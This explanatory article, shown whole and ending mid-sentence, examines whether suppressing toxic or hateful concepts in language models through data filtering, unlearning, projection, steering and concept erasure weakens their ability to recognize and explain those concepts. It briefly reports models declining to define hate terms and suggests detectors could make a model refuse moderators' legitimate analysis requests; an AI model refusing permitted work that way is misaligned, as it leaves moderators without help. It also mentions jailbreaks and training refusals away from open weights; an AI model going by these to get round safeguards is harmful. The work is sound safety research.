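# Does suppressing a harmful concept weaken a model's ability to recognize and discuss it?

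## What does it mean to suppress a concept, and to recognize or discuss it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes slurs, stereotypes and instructions for doing harm. Developers try to keep their models from reproducing such material. Suppression is any intervention meant to make a model represent, know or express a concept less. Many of the same models also moderate content, audit other systems for bias and explain why a request is dangerous. These tasks require some understanding of the suppressed concepts. How much of that understanding remains depends on the suppression method and on what counts as understanding a concept.

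Suppose a content moderator gives a model the post "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" and asks whether it is hateful, and why. Most readers take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses this sentence to explain the dogwhistle, an expression with one meaning for the general public and another, often hateful, for an in-group. To label the post correctly, the model needs recognition, the ability to tell whether a text or request is an instance of the concept. To explain the label, it needs discussion, the ability to explain the concept, its history or its harms without producing an instance of it. Neither task requires production, the ability to write a new antisemitic post in the same code.

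A model's abilities to recognize a concept and to discuss it can fail separately. *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on toxicity detection with explanations, includes a model's explanation of a post containing a coded insult. The explanation was fluent, but it paraphrased the literal wording, missed the insult and wrongly concluded that the post was not hate.

*IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested recognition and discussion as separate tasks, using slang from two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. For recognition, a model had to judge whether a word belonged to the forum's in-group language. For discussion, the model Llama-3.3 had to define the word, and human experts graded the definitions. Adding example posts to the prompt did not consistently improve recognition. But ten example posts, together with fuller instructions, raised the share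 of correct definitions for Incels terms from 44.7% to 90.3%. In a few cases the model declined to define a term because it contained hate speech, so those cases don't show whether the model knew the meaning.

### Why learning to write and learning to understand go together

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Software cuts the training documents into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty for a document, called the loss, is

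L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i and p is the probability that the model gave it in view of everything before it. The loss is small when the model gave the real text high probabilities. After each batch of documents the procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so as to lower the loss.

This formula does not separate reading from writing. Suppose the training data include a forum thread in which one user complains about "cosmopolitan" bankers and the next replies with an antisemitic joke. To give the joke a high probability, the model has to treat "cosmopolitan" as a reference to Jews. The moderator needs that adjustment, but it also makes the model more likely to write the joke when given the start of a similar thread. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but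 not Generate) High-risk Data*, write that the objective "inherently entangles" the two abilities.

Learning to understand hateful text can be partly separated from learning to write it. Each token serves first as a target that the model learns to predict and then as context for predicting later tokens, and only its use as a target trains the model directly to write it. Wang and colleagues build a training method on that difference. A model can also learn about hate from text that is not itself hateful, such as an encyclopedia article that explains antisemitic code words without training the model to write abuse. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that GPT-3, a 2020 model, could give the covert meaning of 80.3% of the dogwhistles in their glossary in at least one attempt. They could not tell whether it had learned those meanings from extremist posts or from articles exposing them. The source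 matters a great deal to a developer who plans to remove the posts and keep the articles.

### Activations, concept directions and probes

A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector called an activation. If texts that contain a concept produce different activations, on average, from texts without it, the difference between the two averages is a concept direction. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes earlier work that extracted such a direction for toxicity from a model's final layer. While a model runs, projection removes the part of its activations that lies along a concept direction, and steering shifts the activations along that direction.

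A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test what they encode. In the usual linear form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) gives a typical recipe. The researchers had a model respond to toxic prompts, averaged its activations over each response, and fitted one probe per layer to predict whether the response was toxic. Another classifier supplied the labels, so the probes learned that classifier's notion of toxicity. They also learned it from text that the model was writing, which is not quite the moderator's situation.

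High probe accuracy shows that a model contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses it when it answers (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, over what researchers conclude from the presence of information alone. A probe may also succeed by relying on shallow features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the confidence of a toxicity probe largely to a few word-level features in the model's earliest layers. A probe that depends on offensive vocabulary could do well on open abuse and still miss a coded term such as "cosmopolitan". When a linear probe fails, this shows only that it cannot recover the property at the chosen point in the model (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

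### Where developers intervene

Developers can suppress a concept at four points:

- In the training data, they remove documents or tokens about the concept before the model trains on them (data filtering).
- In the weights after training, they train the finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge (unlearning).
- In the activations, they change the vectors while the model runs and leave the weights alone.
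- In alignment training, they reward acceptable answers, including refusals, and so work mainly on what the model tends to do.

These methods overlap in practice. Alignment training also changes weights, and in *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify a small set of model components behind toxic output and use them for both run-time steering and permanent fine-tuning. Only filtering prevents the model from learning the material. Every other approach starts with a model that has learned it and may still retain it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, for example, concludes that alignment training may reduce toxic behavior without fully removing the capability.

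### How researchers measure each ability

The standard score for recognition is F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy alone can make a useless system look good. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether moderation models could distinguish derogatory uses of three slurs from reclaimed ones, in which members of the targeted group use the word with pride or affection. About 59% of the 300 posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be about 59% accurate. WildGuard, a guard model (a separate classifier that checks another model's inputs or outputs), flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its accuracy was still 37%, nearly all from derogatory posts, but its F1 for reclaimed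 usage was zero.

Unlike F1, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold a classifier uses to separate yes from no. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUROC or simple accuracy.

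To measure production, researchers usually let a model continue a set of prompts and score the results with a toxicity classifier. For years they have mostly used Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It scores short texts without their context and misses implicit hate that depends on background knowledge. Mendelsohn and colleagues had already tested it on 7,665 sentences built from hateful templates, and it rated the sentences as less toxic when a dogwhistle replaced a group's ordinary name. A model that abused people in coded language could therefore be scored as non-toxic.

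Perspective's scores also change over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that after Jigsaw retrained the service without announcing it, rescoring a widely used set of prompts cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Developers have used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on that data, so the same blind spots affect both steps. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, so later studies will need another measure.

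For requests such as "write malware", the usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Papers call it the attack success rate. A model with a low rate may be unable to comply or only unwilling. To tell these apart, Orgad, Wei and colleagues apply jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals (*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, 2026). They grade each answer from 0 to 1 on willingness and on specific content, so a compliant but empty answer scores low. They measure recognition as accuracy on harmful and harmless examples and have another language model judge the explanations.

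### Why the measurements can disagree

A probe, a fine-tuned classifier and the model's own answer can each give different results for the same model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of them did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

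Most of that information had reached the model's output. Ranking the conclusions by how strongly the model preferred YES to NO gave an AUROC of 0.89. But the model preferred YES so strongly in every case that the ranking never affected its answer. Shifting the cut-off by one constant raised accuracy to 81%. The task was logic, so the figures do not apply to hate speech, but the same mechanism could. If a suppression method shifts a model's threshold for calling something hateful, the model's answers may get much worse while its ability to tell hateful from harmless text stays the same.

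In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 1,700 factual questions. A probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than any score computed from the output probabilities, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. The difference between what a probe finds and what a user gets seems to depend on both the model and the task, which is a reason not to assume it is fixed.

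Prompt wording also affects how often a model shows that it recognizes a concept. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave the covert meaning of a dogwhistle in 8.5% of attempts when the prompt included no explanation, and in 54.3% when it defined "dogwhistle" and hinted at a secret meaning. Chance and Chang gave models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory usage, but these changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. The models repeated the vocabulary of the definitions whichever label they chose, so a good explanation is weak evidence of good recognition.

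Fine-tuning measures how well a model can learn the task from labelled examples. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) test toxicity identification this way in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They fine-tune every model the same way, so any systematic difference must come from the original training data. The comparison is fair, but the labelled examples may also repair part of the loss that the researchers want to measure. Fine-tuning also doesn't always beat a probe. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a linear probe on one model scored about three F1 points higher than a fine-tuned version of another model on one dataset, but lower on two others.

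The measurement that matters depends on how the model is used. A moderator who types a question into a chat window sees only the model's written answer, regardless of what its activations contain. A platform that builds its own classifier on the model's activations can use knowledge that never appears in a chat.

### Two opposing intuitions

One intuition about suppression is that a model cannot identify something it was never exposed to. Coded language supports this intuition because much of it is arbitrary. Stormfront users write KLASP for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and de Kock and colleagues note that no reader could work that out from context. They also see a conflict between two goals, because removing toxic language from the training data so that models don't generate it can leave them unfit for monitoring it. But the exposure need not come from the toxic text itself. Articles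 about extremism, a definition in the prompt or a few examples may be enough, as the improved definitions of Incels slang suggest.

The opposing intuition is that a model cannot misuse what it does not know. Refusals can fail, and when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the refusals away. Wang and colleagues want models to understand toxic text, but they agree that letting a model learn to generate harmful text and suppressing it afterwards leaves the model open to jailbreaks. Leaving the knowledge out looks like stronger protection, but it works only until someone supplies that knowledge, and it also denies the knowledge to moderators.

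Both intuitions can be true. They conflict only when recognition and production draw on the same knowledge. For example, a moderator has to know what KLASP stands for, and so does anyone who wants to use it. But someone can recognize that a request for malware is dangerous without being able to write the malware. Orgad and colleagues report that recognition and production are at least partly separable in the models they tested.

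## Why would blocking a concept inside a model affect its ability to recognize it?

A language model processes a moderator's question with the same layers it uses to write. If those layers represent toxicity along a concept direction, a developer who blocks that direction to prevent toxic writing also changes the activations the model could use to recognize toxicity. The damage to recognition depends on how the developer changes those activations and whether the parts of the model that use them can adjust.

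### Projection and steering

Let x be an activation and v a concept direction of length 1. The dot product v · x measures how far x extends along v, and projection subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

Every activation then has the value zero along v, whatever its value was before. Constant steering subtracts one fixed amount from all activations:

x′ = x − αv

where α is the strength of the steering. Projection erases the differences between texts along v. Steering moves all texts by the same distance, so the differences remain.

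In a made-up example, a model has only two numbers per activation. Activations for toxic texts cluster around (2, 1), those for harmless texts cluster around (0, 1), and v is (1, 0). A later layer, trained before anyone intervened, treats a text as toxic if the first number is above 1.

| Operation | Toxic center | Harmless center | Newly trained linear classifier | Later layer with threshold 1 |
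|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | Separates the groups | Separates the groups |
| Projection along v | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Cannot separate the groups | Treats everything as harmless |
| Steering with α = 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | Separates the groups | Treats everything as harmless |

After projection the two centers coincide, so a linear classifier has no difference between them to use. After steering they are still 2 apart, so a new classifier can separate them with a threshold of −1 instead of 1. But the later layer still uses the threshold of 1, and even the toxic texts now fall below it. A moderator who asks this model about a toxic post would get the same wrong answer after either operation. A platform that trains its own classifier on the activations would see its accuracy drop only after projection.

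Real layers are more complicated than a single threshold on one number, but they were also trained on unaltered activations, and neither operation retrains them.

### Concepts with more than one direction

If the toxic center is instead at (2, 1.5) and the harmless center at (0, 0.5), projection along v moves them to (0, 1.5) and (0, 0.5). The first number no longer distinguishes the groups, but a new classifier can still separate them with a threshold of 1 on the second number because the model encoded the concept redundantly. A real model might represent a slur both as an offensive word and as a reference to an ethnic group, and a developer who removes the first representation would leave the second in place.

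*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for this problem. INLP trains a linear classifier with weights W to predict the concept, then projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. This removes the information that the classifier used. The method then trains a new classifier on the projected activations and repeats the process until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

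INLP was tested on removing gender associations from GloVe vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. At first, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered accuracy only to 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4%. A toxicity direction built from a few obvious insults could also miss part of the concept.

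INLP can also remove too much. In the two-number example, suppose the first classifier relies on the first number and the second classifier on the second. After two rounds, every activation is (0, 0), and anything else those numbers encoded is lost. One projection would have been enough, because the centers differ by (2, 1), and projecting along that direction moves both to (−0.2, 0.4) while leaving one dimension intact. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on the gender experiments from *Null It Out*. A single projection along the difference between the group means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations among other words less.

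### Why equal averages defeat a linear classifier

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* why one projection can suffice. They showed that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept from a set of activations if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Learning nothing means that, under any convex loss (including those normally used to train linear classifiers), no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

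One half of the proof uses the fact that the loss is convex, so the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average activation, or center. A linear classifier therefore cannot do better than it would if every text sat at the center of its class. If all the centers coincide, the classifier would then receive the same input for every text, so a constant guess does just as well. The other half shows that if the centers differ, adjusting a constant classifier slightly to use that difference lowers its loss, so the constant guess was not the best one.

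Many projections make the means equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the method that Belrose and colleagues derive from the theorem, is the one that changes the activations least on average. For a concept with two classes, such as toxic and harmless, their formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the components of the activations vary together (the formula assumes that Σ has an inverse). Each activation moves only along δ. The fraction in brackets determines how far, and it uses Σ to avoid moving texts further than necessary.

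LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both to remove part-of-speech information (18 tags such as noun and verb) from the activations of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left enough information for a classifier to predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

LEACE is precise enough for a developer to apply it at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasure one layer at a time, from first to last, because an edit at one layer changes what the next layer computes. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model had evidently been using the part-of-speech information. But almost every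 word in a sentence has a part of speech that matters for what comes next, so scrubbing a narrower concept such as toxicity could have a far smaller effect. Belrose and colleagues ask for tests on much narrower concepts.

### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

Two groups of texts can have the same average and still differ. Suppose half the toxic texts sit at −1 along some axis, the other half at +1, and all the harmless ones at 0. Both groups average 0, so by the theorem, a linear classifier trained in the usual way makes the same guess for every text. But a classifier that measures distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. Even a linear cut-off set by hand at 0.5 would catch half of the toxic texts without flagging any harmless ones, because the theorem covers only average convex loss, not every way of choosing a cut-off.

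Experiments find a good deal of such leftover information. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the word vectors to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered gender association from them with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one nonlinear classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

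In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on a larger scale, using four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. They measured how well different classifiers could recover an erased attribute. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, linear classifiers reached only 0.538 to 0.554, but small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. These results come from faces rather than hateful posts, but the theorem doesn't depend on the kind of data, and there is no reason to expect text to be immune to this kind of recovery.

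Information that a linear eraser leaves behind matters for a language model's own answers as well as for outside probes, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and may be able to use it.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that a developer cannot feasibly erase the nonlinear information as well without damaging the rest of the activation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) can adjust the strength of their nonlinear method by choosing how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer makes the concept harder to recover, and in some settings probes fall to nearly random accuracy. However, the discarded dimensions may have served other purposes.

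In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress an activation into a vector z, and a second to rebuild the activation from z and the concept label. A penalty pushes z to be statistically independent of the label. If the rebuilding is perfect and z is independent of the label, then z contains everything in the activation except the concept, and no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from it.

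The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything the developer wants to keep. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealized and note that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible without it. In their simulations, small violations did little harm. The assumption may fail more seriously for toxicity, because toxic posts differ from harmless ones in topic, tone and the groups they mention. A rare concept may also share its directions with several others.

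### The cost to related concepts

Erasing a concept can make related concepts harder to detect, even when the erasure works as intended. In a second experiment, He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of hospital X-rays and then tried to detect a collapsed lung, the condition such tubes often treat. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of the images without one.

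LEACE makes the average activation of these two groups equal. Any linear score for a collapsed lung must then have the same average in both groups, even though collapsed lungs are eight times as common in one, so the score becomes less accurate. The AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information was still there in a form that the linear classifier could not use.

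Erasing profanity would weaken a linear hate speech classifier for the same mathematical reason if most of the profane posts in a dataset were hateful and few of the others were. He and colleagues partly fixed the problem for the tube by erasing only the differences it made among patients with the same diagnosis, which cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. The equivalent for profanity would be to erase the differences between profane and clean posts separately within the hateful posts and within the non-hateful ones. That requires a developer to know in advance which related concept to protect, and to have labels for it.

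### Removing a toxic subspace from BERT

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, applied projection to toxicity. They started with toxic sentences and masked the most offensive words one at a time, until a classifier's estimated probability of toxicity fell below 25%. "You're a complete idiot" became "you're a complete" followed by a blank. They ran both versions through BERT and subtracted one vector from the other. The seven directions that best summarized these differences made up their toxic subspace.

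Projecting out the seven directions made toxicity classifiers much less accurate. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 50.0% on comments from the Civil Comments news platform, and from 83.7% to 53.8% on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web sentences. The directions also transferred between datasets. Projecting out those found in Civil Comments left a classifier flagging only 1 in 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments.

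Wang, Sudhakar and Ji trained the classifiers before the removal and did not retrain them afterwards, so the apparent loss of recognition may not mean that the information was gone. In the two-number example, an old threshold labeled everything harmless both when the information was gone and when it had only moved. The BERT classifiers behaved the same way. On Civil Comments, they flagged 834 of 1,000 toxic comments and 300 of 1,000 harmless ones before the removal, and none of either afterwards. A new classifier might have found more information in BERT's many remaining dimensions. The experiment does show that a classifier already in use can stop working when someone edits the activations it relies on.

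The toxicity was also easy to recognize. The researchers derived the subspace from removable words such as "idiot" and kept only toxic examples that a classifier had labelled with high confidence. This selection would probably have excluded a coded post about "cosmopolitans", so we can infer little from the seven directions about whether projection would make a model miss such a post.

### Questioning a steered model about slurs

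Classifier scores measure recognition. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of discussion. They argue that detoxification should stop a model from writing toxic text without erasing its knowledge of toxic language, and they checked whether steering does this.

Their tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions. Each item is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name. To find the toxic ones, the researchers fed in a string of profane and derogatory words, noted which features responded most, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. They then steered against the remaining features in either of two ways:

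- Constant steering subtracts αv from the activation of every token, where v is the direction of one toxic feature.
- Conditional steering subtracts it only where a toxic feature is active above a threshold, either from the whole input or from the individual token that activated it.

Strong constant steering reduced toxicity more than several competing methods in both GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In one setting, GPT-2's toxicity was close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but almost all its output was incoherent from a strength of 1.5, and incoherent text is rarely toxic. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before in most settings. Both models maintained their accuracy on standard benchmarks, but none of those benchmarks tests whether a model can recognize or discuss toxic language.

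Goyal and colleagues ran the knowledge test on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, steering individual tokens. They asked about the history of a swear word, why a list of vulgar words can be harmful, and why racial slurs are harmful. After reading the answers, they concluded that the steered model had retained its knowledge. It gave much the same explanations as the unsteered model, but censored or garbled some of the offensive words. This is close to ideal for a moderator who needs an explanation rather than a quotation.

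The evidence for it is thin. It consists of twelve steered answers (three questions, each at two layers and two steering strengths), and the researchers report no scores or independent raters. A model asked "why are racial slurs such as these harmful?" can also tell from the question that the words are racial slurs and that they do harm, so it can produce a fluent paragraph about oppression and discrimination without knowing what any of the slurs means. The researchers did not ask the steered model to decide whether a post was toxic, define an unfamiliar slur, or distinguish a hateful use from a reclaimed one.

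The form of steering also matters, because token-level steering changes only the tokens that activate a toxic feature, and most tokens in these answers would not. The test did not cover constant steering, which most closely resembles the two-number example. The finding is therefore encouraging for a light, targeted intervention but leaves open what happens under stronger ones.

### Conditional suppression needs a detector

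Conditional steering depends on a form of recognition, because it must detect that a toxic feature is active in a token before subtracting that feature. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built ToxEdit, a system that relies on such detection, and measured what happens without the detector.

ToxEdit works inside one layer of a chat model. A linear classifier uses the activation at the prompt's last token to label the request harmful or harmless. Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, and 2,000 harmless ones, and placed it at the layer where it performed best. They also copied one of that layer's weight matrices and trained the copy to produce safe responses to harmful requests. The model uses the copy when the classifier labels a request harmful, and the original weights otherwise.

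The researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. They sent every request through the edited copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Measure (higher is better) | With detector | Without detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of safe responses to new attacks | 98.55 | 99.29 |
| Similarity to original answers on harmless requests | 95.36 | 6.71 |
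| Fluency on harmless requests | 8.07 | 2.47 |
| Question answering | 62.69 | 57.28 |

The edited weights blocked harmful answers with or without the detector. But without it, the model's replies to harmless requests were nothing like its normal ones. The suppression was usable only because the detector, another part of the model, still detected when to apply it.

The collapse was so large partly because Lu and colleagues did not train the edited weights to preserve normal answers, since the detector would keep harmless requests away from those weights. Methods that edit a model for all inputs do not always cause as large a collapse. One that Lu and colleagues tested for comparison, a form of fine-tuning, kept a similarity score of 64.65 on the same model while making 90.57% of its responses to new attacks safe. Another, DINM, made 99.40% safe, but its similarity score was 3.92.

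A conditional system also depends on an accurate detector. When the researchers left jailbreak prompts out of the detector's training data, the average rate of safe responses fell from 98.55 to 84.93, and similarity on harmless requests fell to 78.79. The detector's mistakes led to harmful answers in some cases and unnecessary interference in others.

A developer who wants this kind of control therefore has a reason to keep the concept readable somewhere in the model. ToxEdit's detector runs before the edited weights act, so the edit cannot impair it. Concept scrubbing would remove linear information about the concept from every layer, including the one such a detector reads. If a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse, a developer may have the less drastic option of altering one and leaving the other for the detector.

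Moderation is harder for these systems because a moderator's legitimate request to explain a hateful post gives the detector plenty of toxic material. Lu and colleagues tested harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, but not requests to analyze harmful text. If the detector responds to the pasted post, the system could route the moderator's question through the weights trained for attacks, and the moderator could get a refusal even though the model had correctly recognized the post.

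## Does filtering toxic text out of the training data make a model worse at detecting toxicity?

Unlike projection and steering, data filtering happens before a model learns anything about toxicity. Developers still use it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed not-safe-for-work content from the training corpus. In the main experiments, filtering did make models worse at detecting toxicity. After researchers fine-tuned the models for the task, performance was usually one or two percent lower, though it was 5% lower with one very strict filter.

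### An early measurement

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained further models on C4 without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity on Perspective API. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. A linear toxicity classifier had an F1 of 0.78 when it used activations from the model trained on unfiltered data, and 0.73 when it used activations from the model trained on the most heavily filtered data.

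That filter removed far more than toxic text. It discarded 78% of C4, although only 0.6% of the documents had a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Perspective therefore rated most of the discarded documents as probably harmless. The resulting model predicted C4 text about as poorly as an unfiltered model a third of its size, so some of the fall in F1 may reflect a generally weaker model rather than a lack of knowledge about toxicity.

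Filtering did, however, make the model worse at predicting toxic text. On the most toxic documents, the filtered model's prediction loss was 3.52, against 2.91 for the small unfiltered model. On the least toxic documents, it did slightly better than the small model, at 2.47 against 2.55. Welbl and colleagues don't report a toxicity classifier built on the small model, which would have helped show how much this weakness affects recognition.

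### The cost of stricter filters

Two years later, Longpre and colleagues measured the trade-off in more detail, as part of a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used five Perspective thresholds to filter C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, scientific papers and code. They also tried an inverse toxicity filter, which removes the least toxic documents and so raises the share of toxic text.

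They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxicity in three datasets and measured its AUROC. Social Bias Frames covers offensive posts and the stereotypes they imply. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them subtle. DynaHate contains hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers, and the researchers used two of its rounds. The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on the full dataset.

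| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

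Filtering at a threshold of 0.7 cut toxic generation by almost a quarter and identification performance by 1.6%, a tradeoff many developers would accept. On the Pile, identification performance fell by 0.5% to 2.7%. The inverse filter gave the best identification on every dataset, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it to anyone whose main goal is to detect toxicity.

The drop varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. Under the strictest C4 filter, AUROC on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 (on a scale of 100), but on the harder round of DynaHate it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Given one random hateful text and one random harmless text from that round, the classifier would rank them in the wrong order 24% of the time instead of 16%. The drop on ToxiGen may have been smaller because Perspective tends to miss implicit hate, so the filter probably left much of it in the training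 data.

The smallest losses could be due to chance, since the researchers trained each version only once. Their two sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4 differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames, which is more than most of the filters lowered the score, but the averages over all the datasets differ by only 0.1 point. Identification also got worse each time the threshold got stricter, on both C4 and the Pile, which chance is unlikely to explain.

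Longpre and colleagues also tested a much cruder filter that drops every document containing a word from a list of obscenities. It removed 21% of C4 and reduced toxicity identification by 1.8%, the same drop as filtering at a Perspective threshold of 0.5, but it reduced toxic generation by only 25.6%, compared with 35.0% for the Perspective filter. The original version of C4 had been filtered with this list, and Welbl and colleagues trained on a version that had been through such a keyword filter. Their "unfiltered" model was therefore trained without a good deal of toxic text, so the drop of 0.05 in F1 may understate the full effect of filtering.

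### Missing toxicity or missing text?

Longpre and colleagues provide good evidence against the explanation that a model trained on 61% of a dataset gets worse at identifying toxicity simply because it was trained on less text. When they removed the 54% of C4 that a quality classifier rated lowest, toxicity identification improved by 1.8%. Removing all code and mathematics from the Pile cut 19% of the data and raised identification by 0.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed the same share lowered it by 1.6%.

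So the kind of text matters more than the amount. But toxicity isn't the only way toxic documents differ from others. In both datasets they were longer than average and had higher text quality, which the researchers trace partly to books, since well-edited novels contain swearing and sex scenes. Removing books, which make up 7% of the Pile, lowered toxicity identification by 1.3%. Removing a similar amount of web pages that Reddit users had recommended lowered it by 1.5%. These sources contain a lot of toxic text but also varied prose on many subjects, and a model may need both to identify toxicity.

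Performance on questions unrelated to toxicity gives a rough idea of how much of the loss is general. At thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5, question answering fell by about as much as toxicity identification did. At 0.3, identification fell much further, by 5.2% compared with 2.7% for question answering. The two tasks use different scores, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that moderate filters mostly make a model slightly worse in general, while severe filters also weaken its ability to recognize toxicity in particular.

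### Rare concepts share directions

Toxic training data may help a model recognize toxicity but also make it write more toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose handling this apparent trade-off by keeping the data and suppressing the toxic output afterwards. They argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which should make it easier to steer.

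Their argument starts from a shortage of space. A language model has to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, so features must share directions, an arrangement called superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where vᵢ is the feature's direction, with length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. Steering along vᵢ also shifts the activation along vⱼ, in proportion to vᵢ · vⱼ. The more entangled a feature is, the more an intervention on it can disturb something else.

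Some entanglement is unavoidable. On a flat surface, three lines through a point can be at most 60 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. For N features in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound sets a minimum for the most entangled feature:

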